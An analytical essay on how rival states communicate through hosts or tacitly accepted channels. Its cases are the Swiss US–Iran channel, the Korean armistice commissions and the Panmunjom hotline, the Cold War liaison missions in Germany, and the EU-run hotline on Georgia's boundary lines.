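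The message of 8 January reached Washington after the missile attack as an encrypted fax from the Swiss embassy, according to a New York Times report relayed by Asia Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*. In it, Iran described the attack as retaliation for Soleimani's death and said it would stop there. Iran could have sent this message without meaning it, but Washington could check some of it. New Lines Magazine's *Target Trump* notes that the missiles severely injured American personnel but killed none. That nobody died and no more missiles followed supported Iran's message.

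Participants on both sides have praised the channel. A senior American official told Hinshaw and colleagues that the Swiss had helped "to convey messages and avoid miscalculation". An Iranian official said that in the desert even a drop of water matters. Both spoke anonymously, and each had reason to present his own government as careful. Neither government has published the messages, and the Swiss government confirmed only that an exchange had taken place. Even Welti, who once ran the channel, writes that he "can only assume" what passed through it that week.

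Iran and the United States might have stopped even without the Swiss. Iran may have planned a limited attack from the start, and Washington had a good reason to stop once it knew that no American had died. If so, the messages confirmed decisions that both sides had already made. That would still be useful, because each government needed to know that the other had finished, but it is a smaller achievement than stopping a war. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, was less impressed than the officials. In a 2020 briefing on a possible US–Iran hotline, it counted January as the third time in eight months that the two countries had reached the brink of war, and said that they had "no effective communication channel".

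### Two wars and an empty embassy

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. On 28 February 2026 the two allies attacked together. Both times the Swiss left Tehran during the fighting.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting begins | 13 June | 28 February |
| Last Swiss staff leave and the embassy closes | 20 June | 11 March |
| Cease-fire | 24 June | 8 April |
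| Embassy reopens | 6 July | Gradually, from late April |

When the FDFA closed the Swiss embassy in Tehran in 2025, it informed both governments and promised to keep passing messages whenever they wanted. It said the mandate could operate "regardless of location". That is hard to reconcile with its announcement when the embassy reopened after 16 days, which said that Switzerland was "once again in a position to fulfil its role" as protecting power. Both statements appear in the same news ticker, the FDFA's *Switzerland reopens its embassy in Iran* (2025). The FDFA (2026) repeated the claim about location when it closed the embassy again the following March, but it worded the next reopening more carefully. The FDFA's *Swiss embassy in Tehran to gradually reopen* (2026) says that Switzerland could again do the work "directly from Iran" and that the channel had stayed open in the meantime.

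The claim is probably right about messages but wrong about much else. Switzerland and Iran have normal diplomatic relations, so Bern can reach Iranian officials without an embassy in Tehran. Consular work depends more on having staff there. During both closures the ministry used a website to inform Americans in Iran of risks, and it still could not issue visas after staff returned each time. Without staff in Tehran, nobody could deliver a message to the foreign minister in person and watch him read it. The ministry cites confidentiality and declines to describe its work under the mandate, so outsiders cannot tell which route replaced the sealed room or how much it carried.

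An embassy that hosts a channel also sends signals of its own. According to Swissinfo's profile of Leitner, people in Tehran watch the Swiss embassy and could take departing staff as a sign of an imminent American attack. In the days before 28 February 2026, the embassy cut its Swiss staff from 14 to 10.

An open channel did not prevent the war. On the day the war began, the FDFA's *Situation in the Middle East* (2026) described the Swiss channel as active, available to both sides and operating "in both directions". The ministry told Reuters the same two days later (Farge, 2026, *U.S.-Iran diplomatic channel remains open, Switzerland says*). The United States and Iran had also held indirect talks in Geneva shortly before the war, with Oman as go-between.

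Washington chose war even though it and Tehran had plenty of ways to communicate. Axios' *Two months, two tracks* (2026) describes talks and war preparations going on at the same time. When American negotiators asked for a concrete proposal, Iran gave them seven pages on its enrichment needs. One official said the document would allow roughly five times the enrichment capability of the 2015 nuclear agreement. Trump told the New York Times that towards the end he had realised the Iranians "weren't going to get there". The newspaper's reconstruction, reprinted in The Nightly as *All the President’s men*, concludes that the talks gave him time to complete the largest American military build-up in the Middle East in a generation.

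A channel can do little when a government believes it understands its rival and has decided to attack. The Swiss channel might have helped if Washington had misread Iran's intentions, but nothing on record suggests that another message would have resolved the disagreement over enrichment. Using talks as cover for a military build-up may also do lasting damage, because it gives Iran a reason to distrust the next offer to talk, no matter who delivers it.

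Limiting a war that has begun is a separate task, and a channel is better suited to it. The sides may need to exchange warnings, arrange the release of prisoners or agree on when to stop shooting. There is little evidence of how well the Swiss did this in 2026. The fighting reached the Gulf states on the first day and lasted until 8 April, and Shafaq News' *Pakistan renews commitment to mediation between US, Iran* (2026) credits Pakistan with the cease-fire. Neither side has said that Swiss messages kept any particular exchange of fire from growing.

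Direct contact between the United States and Iran was easy to break. After five weeks of war, Trump posted a threat, and less than 30 minutes later Iranian officials told Egypt that they had cut off direct communications with the American negotiators, according to a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima. The Iranians were still talking to third countries.

### The argument in Switzerland

Some Swiss politicians want to give up the mandate. Gerhard Pfister of the Centre Party told Swissinfo that the country's good offices are "very bad services to the Iranian people" and that the outbreak of war had made the mandate superfluous. The Social Democratic senator Franziska Roth called the mandate the main reason for Switzerland's softness towards the Iranian government, and said Switzerland had declined to adopt certain European Union sanctions because of it.

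Pfister's party colleague Elisabeth Schneider-Schneiter argued that the war was exactly when Switzerland should use its position to calm the conflict, and wanted the government to offer Geneva for negotiations. Roland Rino Büchel of the Swiss People's Party expected less of the channel but thought closing it would be "bad and pointless". He said that people overstate the mandate, which in practice consists mostly of consular services such as visas, and that Switzerland had no important role while the fighting lasted but could be a platform again once tensions eased.

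The critics' weaker argument is that war made the mandate unnecessary. Two countries at war have more to warn each other about, and Leitner's workload had grown as relations worsened. Roth's objection is harder to answer. If she is right about the sanctions, Switzerland put less pressure on a government that represses its own people in exchange for access, and this harmed Iranians to some extent. Defenders have to weigh that harm against benefits hidden by confidentiality. The ministry could help them by publishing exchanges after some years, but both governments would have to trust it not to publish too soon.

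### Oman, Qatar and Pakistan

Switzerland is no longer the obvious go-between. Oman mediated the indirect talks in Geneva before the war. Pakistan secured the April cease-fire and then, on 11 and 12 April, hosted the highest-level direct talks between the United States and Iran since the break in relations. Those talks ended without agreement.

A few days later Welti argued that Pakistan was not enough as an intermediary. Neither side fully trusted it, he wrote, because it had bombed Iranian territory in January 2024, killing at least nine people, and had helped the Afghan Taliban against American troops. Welti is hardly a neutral judge, since he used to run the Swiss channel and co-founded a consultancy that draws on diplomatic experience. Despite these grievances against Pakistan, the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding named after Islamabad on 17 June, but it soon collapsed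 in disputes over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

The National's *US-Iran talks get off to a shaky start* (2026) reported that American, Iranian, Pakistani and Qatari officials met four days after the signing at the Bürgenstock, a resort above Lake Lucerne, while Trump and Tehran traded threats. Switzerland provided the venue. Qatar and Pakistan mediated the talks and announced the next step, according to Swissinfo's *Iran, US to pursue technical talks in Switzerland* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's analysis *Swiss talks put Qatar, Pakistan at the center of US-Iran de-escalation* attributes their position to Qatar's experience as a broker and to Pakistan's geography, military weight and renewed relevance in Washington.

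Switzerland can offer little of that. Swissinfo's *Swiss maintain efforts to find global peace* reports that the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said at the United Nations in September that Bern could facilitate talks and launch first initiatives but could not compel anyone to compromise. Switzerland and Qatar are only partly rivals, though, because Qatar mediates while the Swiss forward the messages they receive. A government can use the Swiss to send a warning without opening a negotiation.

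### What hosts gain and pay

Switzerland benefits from carrying messages between the two countries. Hinshaw and colleagues describe a small country using this role to gain access to great powers. In early 2020 its diplomats were seeking Washington's approval for Swiss banks to finance exports of food and medicine to Iran. A former ambassador told them that the work was also good for Swiss interests. The role has also brought difficulties, including two overland evacuations, frequent anti-American demonstrations outside the embassy and the argument over sanctions. Neutrality also obliges Switzerland to refuse some requests from the country it represents. On 14 March 2026 the Swiss government rejected two American requests for military overflights connected with the war, while approving three other flights.

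Qatar has suffered more for its role as a host. It is also the main mediator in the Gaza war, and on 9 September 2025 Israeli aircraft struck a building in Doha where Hamas leaders had gathered to discuss an American cease-fire proposal. The strike killed several Hamas members and a Qatari security officer, but the senior leaders survived. Israel's prime minister apologised to Qatar three weeks later. Receiving one party's negotiators had made Doha a target for the other, and Qatar's close ties with the United States had not protected it.

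The war of 2026 hit Qatar again. Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026) lists Qatar and other American allies in the Gulf among the first countries to suffer from it. Iran attacked them for their ties to Washington, so the attacks were not strictly a result of mediating, but they do affect how far others can rely on Qatar's advice. A government that expects missiles if talks fail has a strong desire for peace, which in Kydd's model makes its warnings harder to believe. This war never threatened Swiss territory, so Bern has less reason to exaggerate but also less reason to push for peace.

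Even so, Qatar kept mediating after both attacks. A host with so much at stake may find withdrawing more dangerous than continuing.

### November and December 2026

By the end of the year, Qatar and Pakistan were carrying most of the publicly known messages between Washington and Tehran. In early November, Iran used both countries to send an offer to open the Strait of Hormuz within two days if Washington accepted its terms, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Vermittler führen Gespräche* (2026). Iran's ambassador in Islamabad also said that messages were going through Qatar and Pakistan, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*. On 12 November, Iran's chief negotiator claimed that the Americans had also asked President Putin to arrange direct talks. The White House had not directly answered the claim when The Times of Israel published *Iran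 claims US asked Russia to mediate between Tehran and Washington* (2026).

These efforts had not produced a settlement. On 1 December the Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) described an American blockade of Iranian ports, oil tankers striking mines in the strait, and talks stalled for months. Qatar had given both sides a draft interim agreement. Under the draft, the United States would lift the blockade and release some Iranian assets, Iran would admit nuclear inspectors to the bombed sites, and the strait would then reopen.

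Having several go-betweens created a risk of mixed messages. Xinhua, relaying a report by Axios, described a White House meeting on 3 December between Vice President Vance and officials from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Qatar usually talks to the speaker of Iran's parliament, its foreign minister and the secretary of its national security council. The Emirates had been building a channel to the commander of the Revolutionary Guards in recent months. Vance wanted to hear how each mediator judged Iran's position and to make sure both gave the Iranians the same message.

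Sending one written text through a single channel avoids this kind of confusion, but the text reaches only the officials who meet with Swiss diplomats. None of these late accounts describes a Swiss role. The Swiss channel may have stopped carrying messages, or the Swiss government may be keeping its work confidential, as it usually does.

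## Korea and Cold War Germany: liaison the parties tolerated without endorsing

Iran and the United States both agreed to let Switzerland carry their messages. The arrangements in Korea and Cold War Germany depended, to different degrees, on tacit acceptance, in which a side uses or tolerates something it does not formally recognise. In Korea, neutral officers have worked for three decades on a border where one of the two sides regards their commission as defunct. Near their meeting hut, soldiers from the two sides telephone each other directly twice a day. The Soviet and Western armies in Cold War Germany also had no neutral intermediary. Each let the other's officers drive around its territory in uniform, knowing that they were spying.

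### Neutral inspectors in Korea

The Korean War stopped in July 1953 with an armistice between military commanders, and no peace treaty followed. The United Nations Command (UNC), the American-led force that had fought for South Korea, signed for one side, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders signed for the other.

The armistice, in the English text published by the USC US-China Institute, created two permanent commissions. The Military Armistice Commission had ten senior officers, five from each side, and no chairman. It settled violations by negotiation and carried messages between the opposing commanders. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission handled inspections. Neither side could bring extra troops or weapons into Korea, though each could replace worn-out equipment piece for piece, and neutral officers watched the ports to check that both sides complied.

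The UNC nominated Sweden and Switzerland to the neutral commission, while the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. A country counted as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea, so two Soviet allies qualified. Each side could therefore trust the two members it had nominated, but not necessarily the other two.

The commission had twenty inspection teams. Five were stationed at ports and other entry points in the South, five were at similar places in the North, and ten stayed in reserve. Half the officers in every team came from Sweden and Switzerland and half from Poland and Czechoslovakia. Each team reported jointly. An officer who disagreed could file a separate report, but it counted only as information, so either half of a team could block a common finding. The inspectors had the same immunities as diplomats, and the two sides split the cost.

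The inspections lasted less than three years. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, wanted the inspectors gone. In August 1955 about 1,200 railway workers and 300 war veterans tried to storm their compound at the port of Incheon, and American troops held the crowd back with tear gas. The United States also believed that North Korea was rearming out of the inspectors' sight. On 31 May 1956 the UNC told the teams to leave the southern ports. They left on 9 June, and the teams in the North withdrew within days. A year later the UNC announced that it no longer felt bound by the ban on new weapons, and in January 1958 American nuclear-armed rockets arrived in the South.

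So the UNC took away the commission's main job decades before North Korea rejected the commission. After that, the neutral officers mostly forwarded the two sides' reports of soldiers entering and leaving Korea. Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission* describes this as a shift from a military role to a largely diplomatic one. Yet Jonsson, in a study of the commission's early years, finds that both Koreas wanted it to stay after 1956 and 1957. It no longer interfered with anyone. Its chief historian called it a facade that the parties kept because they feared the void that abolishing it would leave.

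### North Korea's rejection and what remains

The collapse of communism in Europe broke the balance between the four members. When the country split in 1993, North Korea refused to accept the Czech Republic as Czechoslovakia's successor on the commission and forced the Czech officers out of their camp that April. In November 1994 it told Poland that the Polish appointment had expired, and the Poles had to leave their camp on the northern side in 1995. According to VOA (2011), the American government's broadcaster, North Korea blames the United States for destroying the commission's neutrality and calls the Swiss and Swedes' continued presence "a poor charade".

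The complaint has some force. By Kydd's argument, a Polish officer who told North Korea in 1970 that a southern exercise was harmless would have been believable because he came from a friendly state, and by 1994 North Korea had no friendly state left on the commission. But the armistice allowed the two sides to amend it, so they could have looked for new members, whereas North Korea chose to expel the old ones.

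Poland never gave up its seat. According to the Swedish Armed Forces' *South Korea, NNSC*, two Polish officers join the commission for short periods about twice a year, and they now reach Panmunjom, the truce village on the border, from the South. Poland also took part in the annual consultations described in the Swiss government's *2021 Joint Statement by Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission Member States*. Its attendance matters legally because, under the armistice, the commission may act only when each side's nominees are present in equal numbers. The same side nominated Switzerland and Sweden, so they need Poland to meet that condition, and one Polish and one Swedish member are enough.

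Five Swiss and five Swedish officers do the daily work, down from about 400 people from the four countries in 1953. They inspect guard posts and weapon positions, observe exercises in the South, and conduct special investigations into suspected violations (Swiss Armed Forces, 2023). According to the Swedish account, they also teach South Korean units about the armistice. Reuters' *Cow bells in the DMZ* describes their weekly meetings in a light blue hut that straddles the border.

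The inspections have shifted toward the UNC itself. In 2005 the American general in charge of the UNC asked the Swiss and Swedes to monitor the large exercises that North Korea calls aggressive. Stars and Stripes' *DMZ commission marks 3000th meeting* (2007) quotes a delegate who wanted to spend most of the commission's resources on checking whether the UNC complied with the armistice. Such inspections are a real check on one side, and North Korea ought to be the main audience for them.

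But for years North Korea ignored the reports that the officers prepared for it on southern troop movements. The officers used to open the hut's northern door to show that a new report was ready. They stopped in 2014, after North Korea indicated that it considered an open door an offensive gesture. The Swedish Armed Forces report continuous contact with the southern side but currently none with the northern side. A Swedish admiral on the commission told VOA that it was "sad that we don't have a body that works on both sides".

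The Better Evidence Project's *Preventing Renewed Interstate Conflict On The Korean Peninsula* credits the two armistice commissions together with helping to contain the conflict between 1953 and 1995, but rates their impact as "Limited". The neutral commission deserves little of that credit, since its inspections stopped in 1956. Most of the credit probably belongs to the Military Armistice Commission, where officers from the two armies met.

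### The telephone at Panmunjom

The UNC and the North Korean army also have a telephone line. The southern end is in the Joint Duty Office, about 12 metres from the North, according to Asia Economy's *UN Command Maintains 24-Hour Hotline with North Korea*. Because the UNC is a party to the armistice and has a side in the conflict, the hotline has no neutral host.

The UN Command (UNC) and North Korea speak by phone at 9:30 and 15:30 every day (Stilwell, 2020, *One Navy officer and a pink phone prevent all-out war*). Most of the calls only test the line. The Statesman's *UN Command passes 86 messages to N Korea via direct communication line* reports that the UNC sent 86 messages in one year, about one every four days, or one for every eight or nine line checks. Yang's *Pink North Korea Direct Hotline Released by UN Command* gives an earlier count of 130 notifications exchanged as of 2019.

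The United Nations Command's *Index to Agreements Subsequent to the Signing of the Armistice Agreement* (2017) lists some of the business between the two armies. It includes agreements on returning soldiers' remains, procedures for talks between generals, and two agreements, from 2000 and 2002, that opened parts of the buffer zone between the Koreas. The UNC and the North Korean army made the last two directly with each other, so North Korea was still willing to do armistice business with its opponent years after expelling the Poles.

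The document also shows that the two sides kept telephones in place after a killing. On 18 August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the shared area at Panmunjom, where guards from both sides had until then mixed freely. Less than three weeks later the two sides agreed to separate the guards. Each side had to remove its posts, personnel and other facilities from the other's half of the area, except the telephones in the duty officers' offices. The senior officers on both sides approved the terms by message at seven that evening.

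Politics has done more damage to the line than violence. The daily calls stopped in 2013. They were running again by February 2020, and Stilwell describes them as the first since 2013. The two armies kept some contact in the interval. In 2017 an American official told Military Times, "We still pass messages" (*Lines of communication still open at DMZ separating North and South Korea*).

North Korea cut off the roughly 50 lines that the two Koreas had opened since 1971, including one between their leaders, but not the UNC line. In August 2021 it was again ignoring Seoul's calls, this time over joint exercises between South Korea and the United States (Kim, 2021, *Inter-Korean Hotlines Go Cold*). The exercises were mostly computer simulations.

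American forces took part in those exercises too, so anger at the exercises alone can't explain why North Korea stopped answering Seoul but kept answering the American-led UN Command. The two lines probably serve different purposes for North Korea. Refusing Seoul's calls embarrasses a South Korean government that wants dialogue, while refusing the UN Command's calls would mostly deprive North Korea of a way to deal with a stray soldier or an accidental shot.

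### The line in 2026

A UNC caption in *The United Nations Command-Korean People's Army Hotline* (Trembath, 2024) describes contact at set times twice a day. In October 2026 the UNC's deputy commander, Lieutenant General Scott Winter, again spoke of contact twice a day, so the line probably worked through 2025 as well. The two sides had much to discuss over it in 2026.

In January North Korea accused the South of flying drones into its airspace. Seoul opened an inquiry and promised to prevent a recurrence. Bosack (2026), in *How the UN Command can help avert conflict with North Korea*, sees a role for the UN Command (UNC) as a quieter crisis manager in such incidents. In June South Korea, the UNC's ally, called North Korea's new border fencing a violation of the armistice, and the UNC disputed that description (Bahk 2026, *UNC, S. Korean gov't clash over NK's border activity*). It was their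 second dispute over border issues in a few months.

Then on 21 September mines injured three South Korean soldiers in the buffer zone. South Korean and UNC investigators found another live North Korean mine about ten metres south of the border. The Korea Times' *UNC confirms armistice violation as military demands NK apology* (2026) reports that Seoul demanded an apology. Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the incident a "self-staged farce" and threatened retaliation if southern troops fired on northern border units. The UNC found a violation and promised to deal with it through the armistice's established mechanisms.

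The Korea Times' *UNC deputy commander stresses 'careful, transparent' approach after DMZ mine blast* (2026) reports that the UNC found only that the mine's presence broke the armistice, while Seoul concluded that North Korea was behind the explosion. Critics in Seoul considered the UNC passive. Winter, the deputy commander, said the UNC reports incidents to the North Korean army "straight away", but would not say whether it had raised this one.

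The lack of joint fact-finding mattered more here than the speed of the line. The two sides could exchange an accusation and a denial by telephone, but they could not establish who had laid the mine. Under the armistice, joint teams with half their officers from each side were supposed to investigate violations in the buffer zone. The investigators in September 2026 all came from the southern side, so North Korea could call their findings a fabrication without disowning a report that one of its own officers had signed.

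In early November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for the two Koreas to restore their communication channels. His spokesman said links between the two militaries could help prevent accidents or miscalculations, according to The Korea Times' *UN chief calls for restoration of inter-Korean communication channels amid DMZ tensions* (2026). The UNC line had not replaced those direct links. A South Korean officer who wants to warn the North about a patrol depends on an American-led command that sometimes disagrees with his government.

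### Why the neutral commission survives without the traffic

One of the parties rather than the neutral commission runs the channel that works, partly because the armistice gave the job of carrying messages to officers from the two armies. Their offices already had telephones when North Korea turned against the neutrals. These officers can also act on what they hear, while a Swiss officer on the commission could only pass it on. A UNC duty officer can get a patrol halted, and his North Korean counterpart can warn the guard posts opposite.

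The neutral commission survives mainly because the southern side wants it. Its camp is south of the border line, and the American army maintains the buildings. In return, the UN Command gets outside witnesses who can confirm that it is complying with the armistice. Sweden and Switzerland get a modest but respected role, and the Swiss Armed Forces call the work their longest-running peacekeeping mission. Closing the commission would also mean dismantling part of an armistice that nobody has replaced.

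North Korea could expel the Czechs and Poles because their camps were on its territory, but it can't expel the Swiss and Swedes without attacking them, so their presence is weak evidence that it accepts them. Where North Korea does have a choice, such as whether to collect reports or meet the officers, its behavior points to rejection. The telephone is the better example of tacit acceptance, because North Korea could leave it ringing without consequence.

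### The liaison missions in Germany

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and the United States each occupied a zone of Germany, and their staffs needed a way to deal with one another. On 16 September 1946, the British and Soviet chiefs of staff in Germany signed an agreement to exchange military missions. The Soviet Union made similar agreements with the French and Americans in 1947.

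Under the British–Soviet agreement, the missions' purpose was to maintain "Liaison between the staff of the two Commanders-in-Chief". The agreement also fixed their size, and the Soviet mission in each Western zone was the same size as that Western power's mission in the Soviet zone.

| Mission in the Soviet zone | Passes |
|---|---|
| British | 31 (11 officers and up to 20 others) |
| French | 18 |
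| American | 14 |

A pass let its holder travel through the other side's zone, except for restricted areas. On a typical tour, an officer, a non-commissioned officer and a driver travelled in uniform in a marked car. They might stay out for several days, sleeping in the woods.

The missions did some ordinary liaison, such as passing an occasional formal message, laying wreaths, and inviting Soviet officers to parties and parades, but much of their work was spying. Tours counted tanks and followed troop movements. One British officer measured the gun of a new Soviet armoured vehicle by pressing an apple into the muzzle. Soldiers put up "no entry" signs around military sites, and the British used the signs to decide where to go. The Soviet missions in the West did similar work and also ran agents.

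Neither side had agreed to this part, but both knew about it and kept issuing passes. They controlled it through small penalties. East German security police followed the cars. If Soviet troops caught a tour in the wrong place, they detained it for a while at their local headquarters, and a persistent offender could lose his pass. The Soviet command had a permanent office to issue passes and handle official business with the British mission. When anti-British disturbances damaged the mission's house in Potsdam in 1958, the Soviet authorities supplied a new one and paid compensation.

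The missions also avoided recognizing East Germany. They refused to acknowledge the authority of its army or police, and a detained officer would talk only to the local Soviet commander. East Germany had to put up with foreign soldiers on its roads under agreements it had not made.

The missions' spying could reduce the danger of war. A government planning an attack can easily deny it by telephone, but its army can't easily hide hundreds of tanks leaving their barracks from patrols that may be parked near the gate. When the missions found no preparations for an attack, they gave their governments better evidence than any message could. They could do this only because they were allowed to look, and the restricted areas left gaps in what they could see.

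### The killing of Major Nicholson

In March 1985 a Soviet sergeant, Aleksandr Ryabtsev, shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer on a tour in East Germany. Nicholson was the only officer of the American mission to die on duty, although members of British and French tours had died before him. Moscow claimed he had entered a restricted area, and Washington denied it. The killing caused serious tension, but the missions continued until October 1990, when German reunification removed the reason for them.

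Reciprocity is a plausible explanation. Closing the Soviet mission in the American zone would have punished Moscow, but Moscow could then have cancelled the 14 American passes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government gains 5 units a year from its own mission and loses 3 a year from the opposing one, for a net gain of 2. If it leaves a killing unpunished, it loses 8 units in credibility. The government is then better off keeping the missions if it expects them to last more than four further years. In 1985 the American mission was already 38 years old, and few people expected the Cold War to end soon.

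In this case reciprocity replaced some of what a host provides. Each side was acceptable to the other because each had let the other in on equal terms. Reciprocity also gave the staff some protection, since anyone who mistreated the other side's officers put his own at risk. But one sergeant's actions could defeat that protection, as Nicholson's death shows.

It did not produce a shared account of the shooting. A neutral commission of inquiry might have established where Nicholson was standing and whether the area was closed, but the two governments had only their own officers, who had strong reasons to support their own side.

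Reciprocity can also make a liaison arrangement collapse faster. When the UNC sent the inspectors away from South Korea's ports in 1956, those in the North were gone within days. Germany probably differed because each side there valued the information its own missions gathered. In Korea, the UNC had concluded that the inspectors were missing North Korea's rearmament, so it lost little when the northern inspections ended too.

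This suggests that rivals can do without a host only if each has something it wants to keep that the other can take away. A small company and a large one might find this condition hard to meet, because the large one would lose little if the exchange stopped.

### What counts as acceptance, and what ends it

Behaviour shows acceptance only if the party could have behaved otherwise.

| Behaviour | How a side can withhold it | An example |
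|---|---|---|
| Answering calls | It leaves the telephone ringing | North Korea ignores Seoul's calls in August 2021 |
| Issuing passes | It refuses or cancels them | Soviet authorities could cancel a persistent offender's pass |
| Letting staff stay | It orders them out | North Korea forces out the Czechs in 1993 |
| Receiving reports | It leaves them uncollected | North Korea ignores the Swiss and Swedish reports |

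An answered call is the weakest of these signs, since a duty officer may pick up without any decision by his government. A pass is stronger because an official has to approve a particular foreigner in writing. Repairing the arrangement after damage may be the strongest sign, because a party that was merely failing to prevent the arrangement would have no reason to restore it. The Soviet authorities did this in Potsdam, as did both armies when they spared the telephones in 1976.

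The killings of 1976 and 1985 did not end the channels. Changes in the parties' politics did much more harm. North Korea stopped accepting the neutral commission when the countries it had nominated changed sides, and it stopped answering Seoul to protest against exercises. The German missions closed when the border they watched disappeared. This makes sense, because both armies have a new reason to talk after a killing but may have none after a political change. But two killings are a small sample, and both came after the channels had lasted more than twenty years, so a newer channel might not have survived them.

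When a party that never formally joined a channel stops answering, the other side has to work out whether the cause is a political decision or a broken cable. The fixed calls at Panmunjom shorten this period of uncertainty. If nobody answers at 9:30 or 15:30, the duty officers know by the afternoon that something is wrong and can start looking for another route before they have an urgent message to send.

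## The hotline and incident meetings on Georgia's boundary lines

The European Union runs a hotline in Georgia that connects Georgian officials with Russian border guards and with the authorities of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions that almost every government regards as part of Georgia. It carries about five messages a day, compared with one every few days on the telephone at Panmunjom. Many are about lost cattle, patients on their way to hospital or farmers detained by border guards.

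Russia and Georgia fought a short war in August 2008, and the EU mediated the cease-fire. On 1 October, the unarmed European Union Monitoring Mission (EUMM) began patrolling the lines that separate Abkhazia and South Ossetia from the rest of Georgia. According to *The EU's mission contributing to stability in Georgia since 2008* (Kakalashvili, 2026), Russia ended two older missions in the country. It blocked the renewal of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) mission in December 2008 and vetoed an extension for the United Nations observers in June 2009. Russia has no vote on the EU's mission, but Russia and the authorities in the two regions do not let its monitors in, so the monitors can patrol only the side that Georgia's government controls.

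In 2009, talks in Geneva led to the hotline and the Incident Prevention and Response Mechanism, a regular meeting that the Mission and the OSCE lead jointly. In InterpressNews' *EUMM Head*, the Mission's head, Bettina Patricia Boughani, dates the first meeting to 23 April 2009. The plan in Geneva was to meet weekly and use the hotline for contact before meetings. The participants now meet about seven times a year in Ergneti, a village beside the South Ossetian line. They held their 134th meeting there on 8 September 2026 and their 135th on 22 October.

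### How the parties take part without conceding status

All hotline calls go through the EUMM's duty officer, who takes a call from one side and then calls the other. The EUMM's *Reducing tensions by phone* (2016) describes six contacts outside the Mission: one in Georgia's State Security Service, two for the South Ossetian authorities, one for the Abkhaz authorities, and one for the Russian border guards in each region. The hotline runs on ordinary mobile phones. Two Mission officers, both former border guards or police who speak English and Russian, take turns on 24-hour duty for a week or two at a time. They usually stay at least two years, so their counterparts get to know them.

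This arrangement lets a Georgian official get an answer from South Ossetia without calling a government that Georgia does not recognise. It also helps that everyone with a phone is called a "Hotline Holder" and everyone at Ergneti is called a "participant". The Mission lists one contact as "South Ossetian/Tskhinvali", which combines the name the region's authorities use with the one Georgia prefers, taken from the region's main city. The Mission also has its own term for the boundary line.

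| The Mission | Georgian officials | South Ossetian officials |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative Boundary Line | Occupation line | State border |
| South Ossetia/Tskhinvali | Occupied Tskhinvali region | Republic of South Ossetia |
| Detention | Illegal detention | Detention for violating the border |

After each meeting, the two hosts publish a neutral statement, while the Georgian and South Ossetian delegates brief reporters in their own words. The political talks in Geneva deal with who owns the territory, and the Mission only supplies information there.

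South Ossetian officials accept this channel more openly than North Korea accepts the neutral commission. Their representative, Igor Kochiev, said in December 2025 that the meetings helped maintain "a calm and more predictable situation", according to Civil.ge's *129th IPRM Meeting Held in Ergneti* (2025). EUMM's *130th Incident Prevention and Response Mechanism meeting takes place in Ergneti* (2026) reports that all participants commended the hotline a month later.

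### From a detention to a release

Anyone who crosses the line outside an official crossing point, even by accident, risks detention. The Mission's bulletin shows what happens next through an invented case in which two teenagers go swimming in a river near the line and do not come home.

1. At 18:48 an officer on their side calls the Mission and asks it to request their release.
2. At 19:06 the Mission's duty officer calls the other side, which promises to find out whether it is holding them.
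3. At 20:24 the other side confirms that it has two people, one of them under age, and asks for their identity documents.
4. At 20:38 the first officer reports that the documents are ready.
5. At 20:48, after another call about terms, the other side offers to hand over the younger one at a crossing point at 21:30.
6. At 21:59 the first officer confirms that the teenager has arrived and thanks everyone.
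7. At 17:01, evidently the next day, the other side calls to arrange the second handover for 18:00.

It takes 96 minutes just to confirm the detention, because the officer who receives the question has to ask his chain of command. If he needs longer, he is supposed to call back and say how long. The Mission opens a case and logs every step.

The Mission also uses the hotline to coordinate transport for patients who cross the line for medical treatment, which Georgia offers free or partly free to residents of both regions. In both kinds of case, each side can easily check whether the other kept its promise by seeing whether the teenager or the ambulance arrives at the crossing point. Each kept promise gives the officers some reason to believe the next message, even if they cannot check it.

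Real detentions vary much more in length.

| Who | Detained | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Gela Berianidze, from the village of Bershueti | 31 October 2026 | Within about a day |
| Two men | 3 September 2026 | By 9 October 2026 |
| Two men | 16 September 2024 | October 2026 |

The State Security Service credited the hotline and other means it did not describe in all three cases. Kavkaz Uzel (2026), a news site covering the Caucasus, and The Messenger's *The News in Brief* (2026) reported the first case. The Georgian news site Грузия Online reported the other two, those of the September detainees and the men held since 2024.

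The detaining side's view of the crossing seems to matter more than the hotline. A call can quickly bring a case to the right official, but that official decides whether to release the detainee. South Ossetia's security agency said that Berianidze had crossed unintentionally, and it expelled him the next day. DFWatch's *Georgia demands release of detainees at Ergneti talks* (2026) reports that Kochiev gave the same reason for expelling three of the five Georgians who had crossed since late July. He said that the other two, hunters who had strayed over the line, were still under investigation. They are probably the men in the second row, since a South Ossetian court fined two Georgians on 9 October, the day Georgia reported the men in that row free.

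### What the calls are about

Before the hotline formally existed, the Mission's liaison officers arranged exchanges of prisoners of war through sporadic phone calls that the parties did not always answer. Some callers invented incidents to draw the Mission's patrols away from places where they did not want witnesses. Any host that both carries messages and monitors faces the risk that a false message will divert its monitors.

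The first call in the Mission's log came at 17:45 on 15 May 2009. The caller reported three armed men in camouflage confronting a checkpoint on the opposite side, and asked for help preventing an escalation. The hotline was activated 33 times that year.

| Year | All activations | Detentions | Medical crossings and transport of the dead | Early warnings | Explosions and shootings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
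| 2011 | 260 | 112 | 2 | 27 | 27 |
| 2012 | 465 | 81 | 0 | 42 | 113 |
| 2013 | 600 | 142 | 5 | 23 | 42 |
| 2014 | 667 | 189 | 66 | 36 | 37 |
| 2015 | 1,108 | 368 | 231 | 85 | 64 |
| 2016, to October | 1,417 | 483 | 194 | 211 | 57 |

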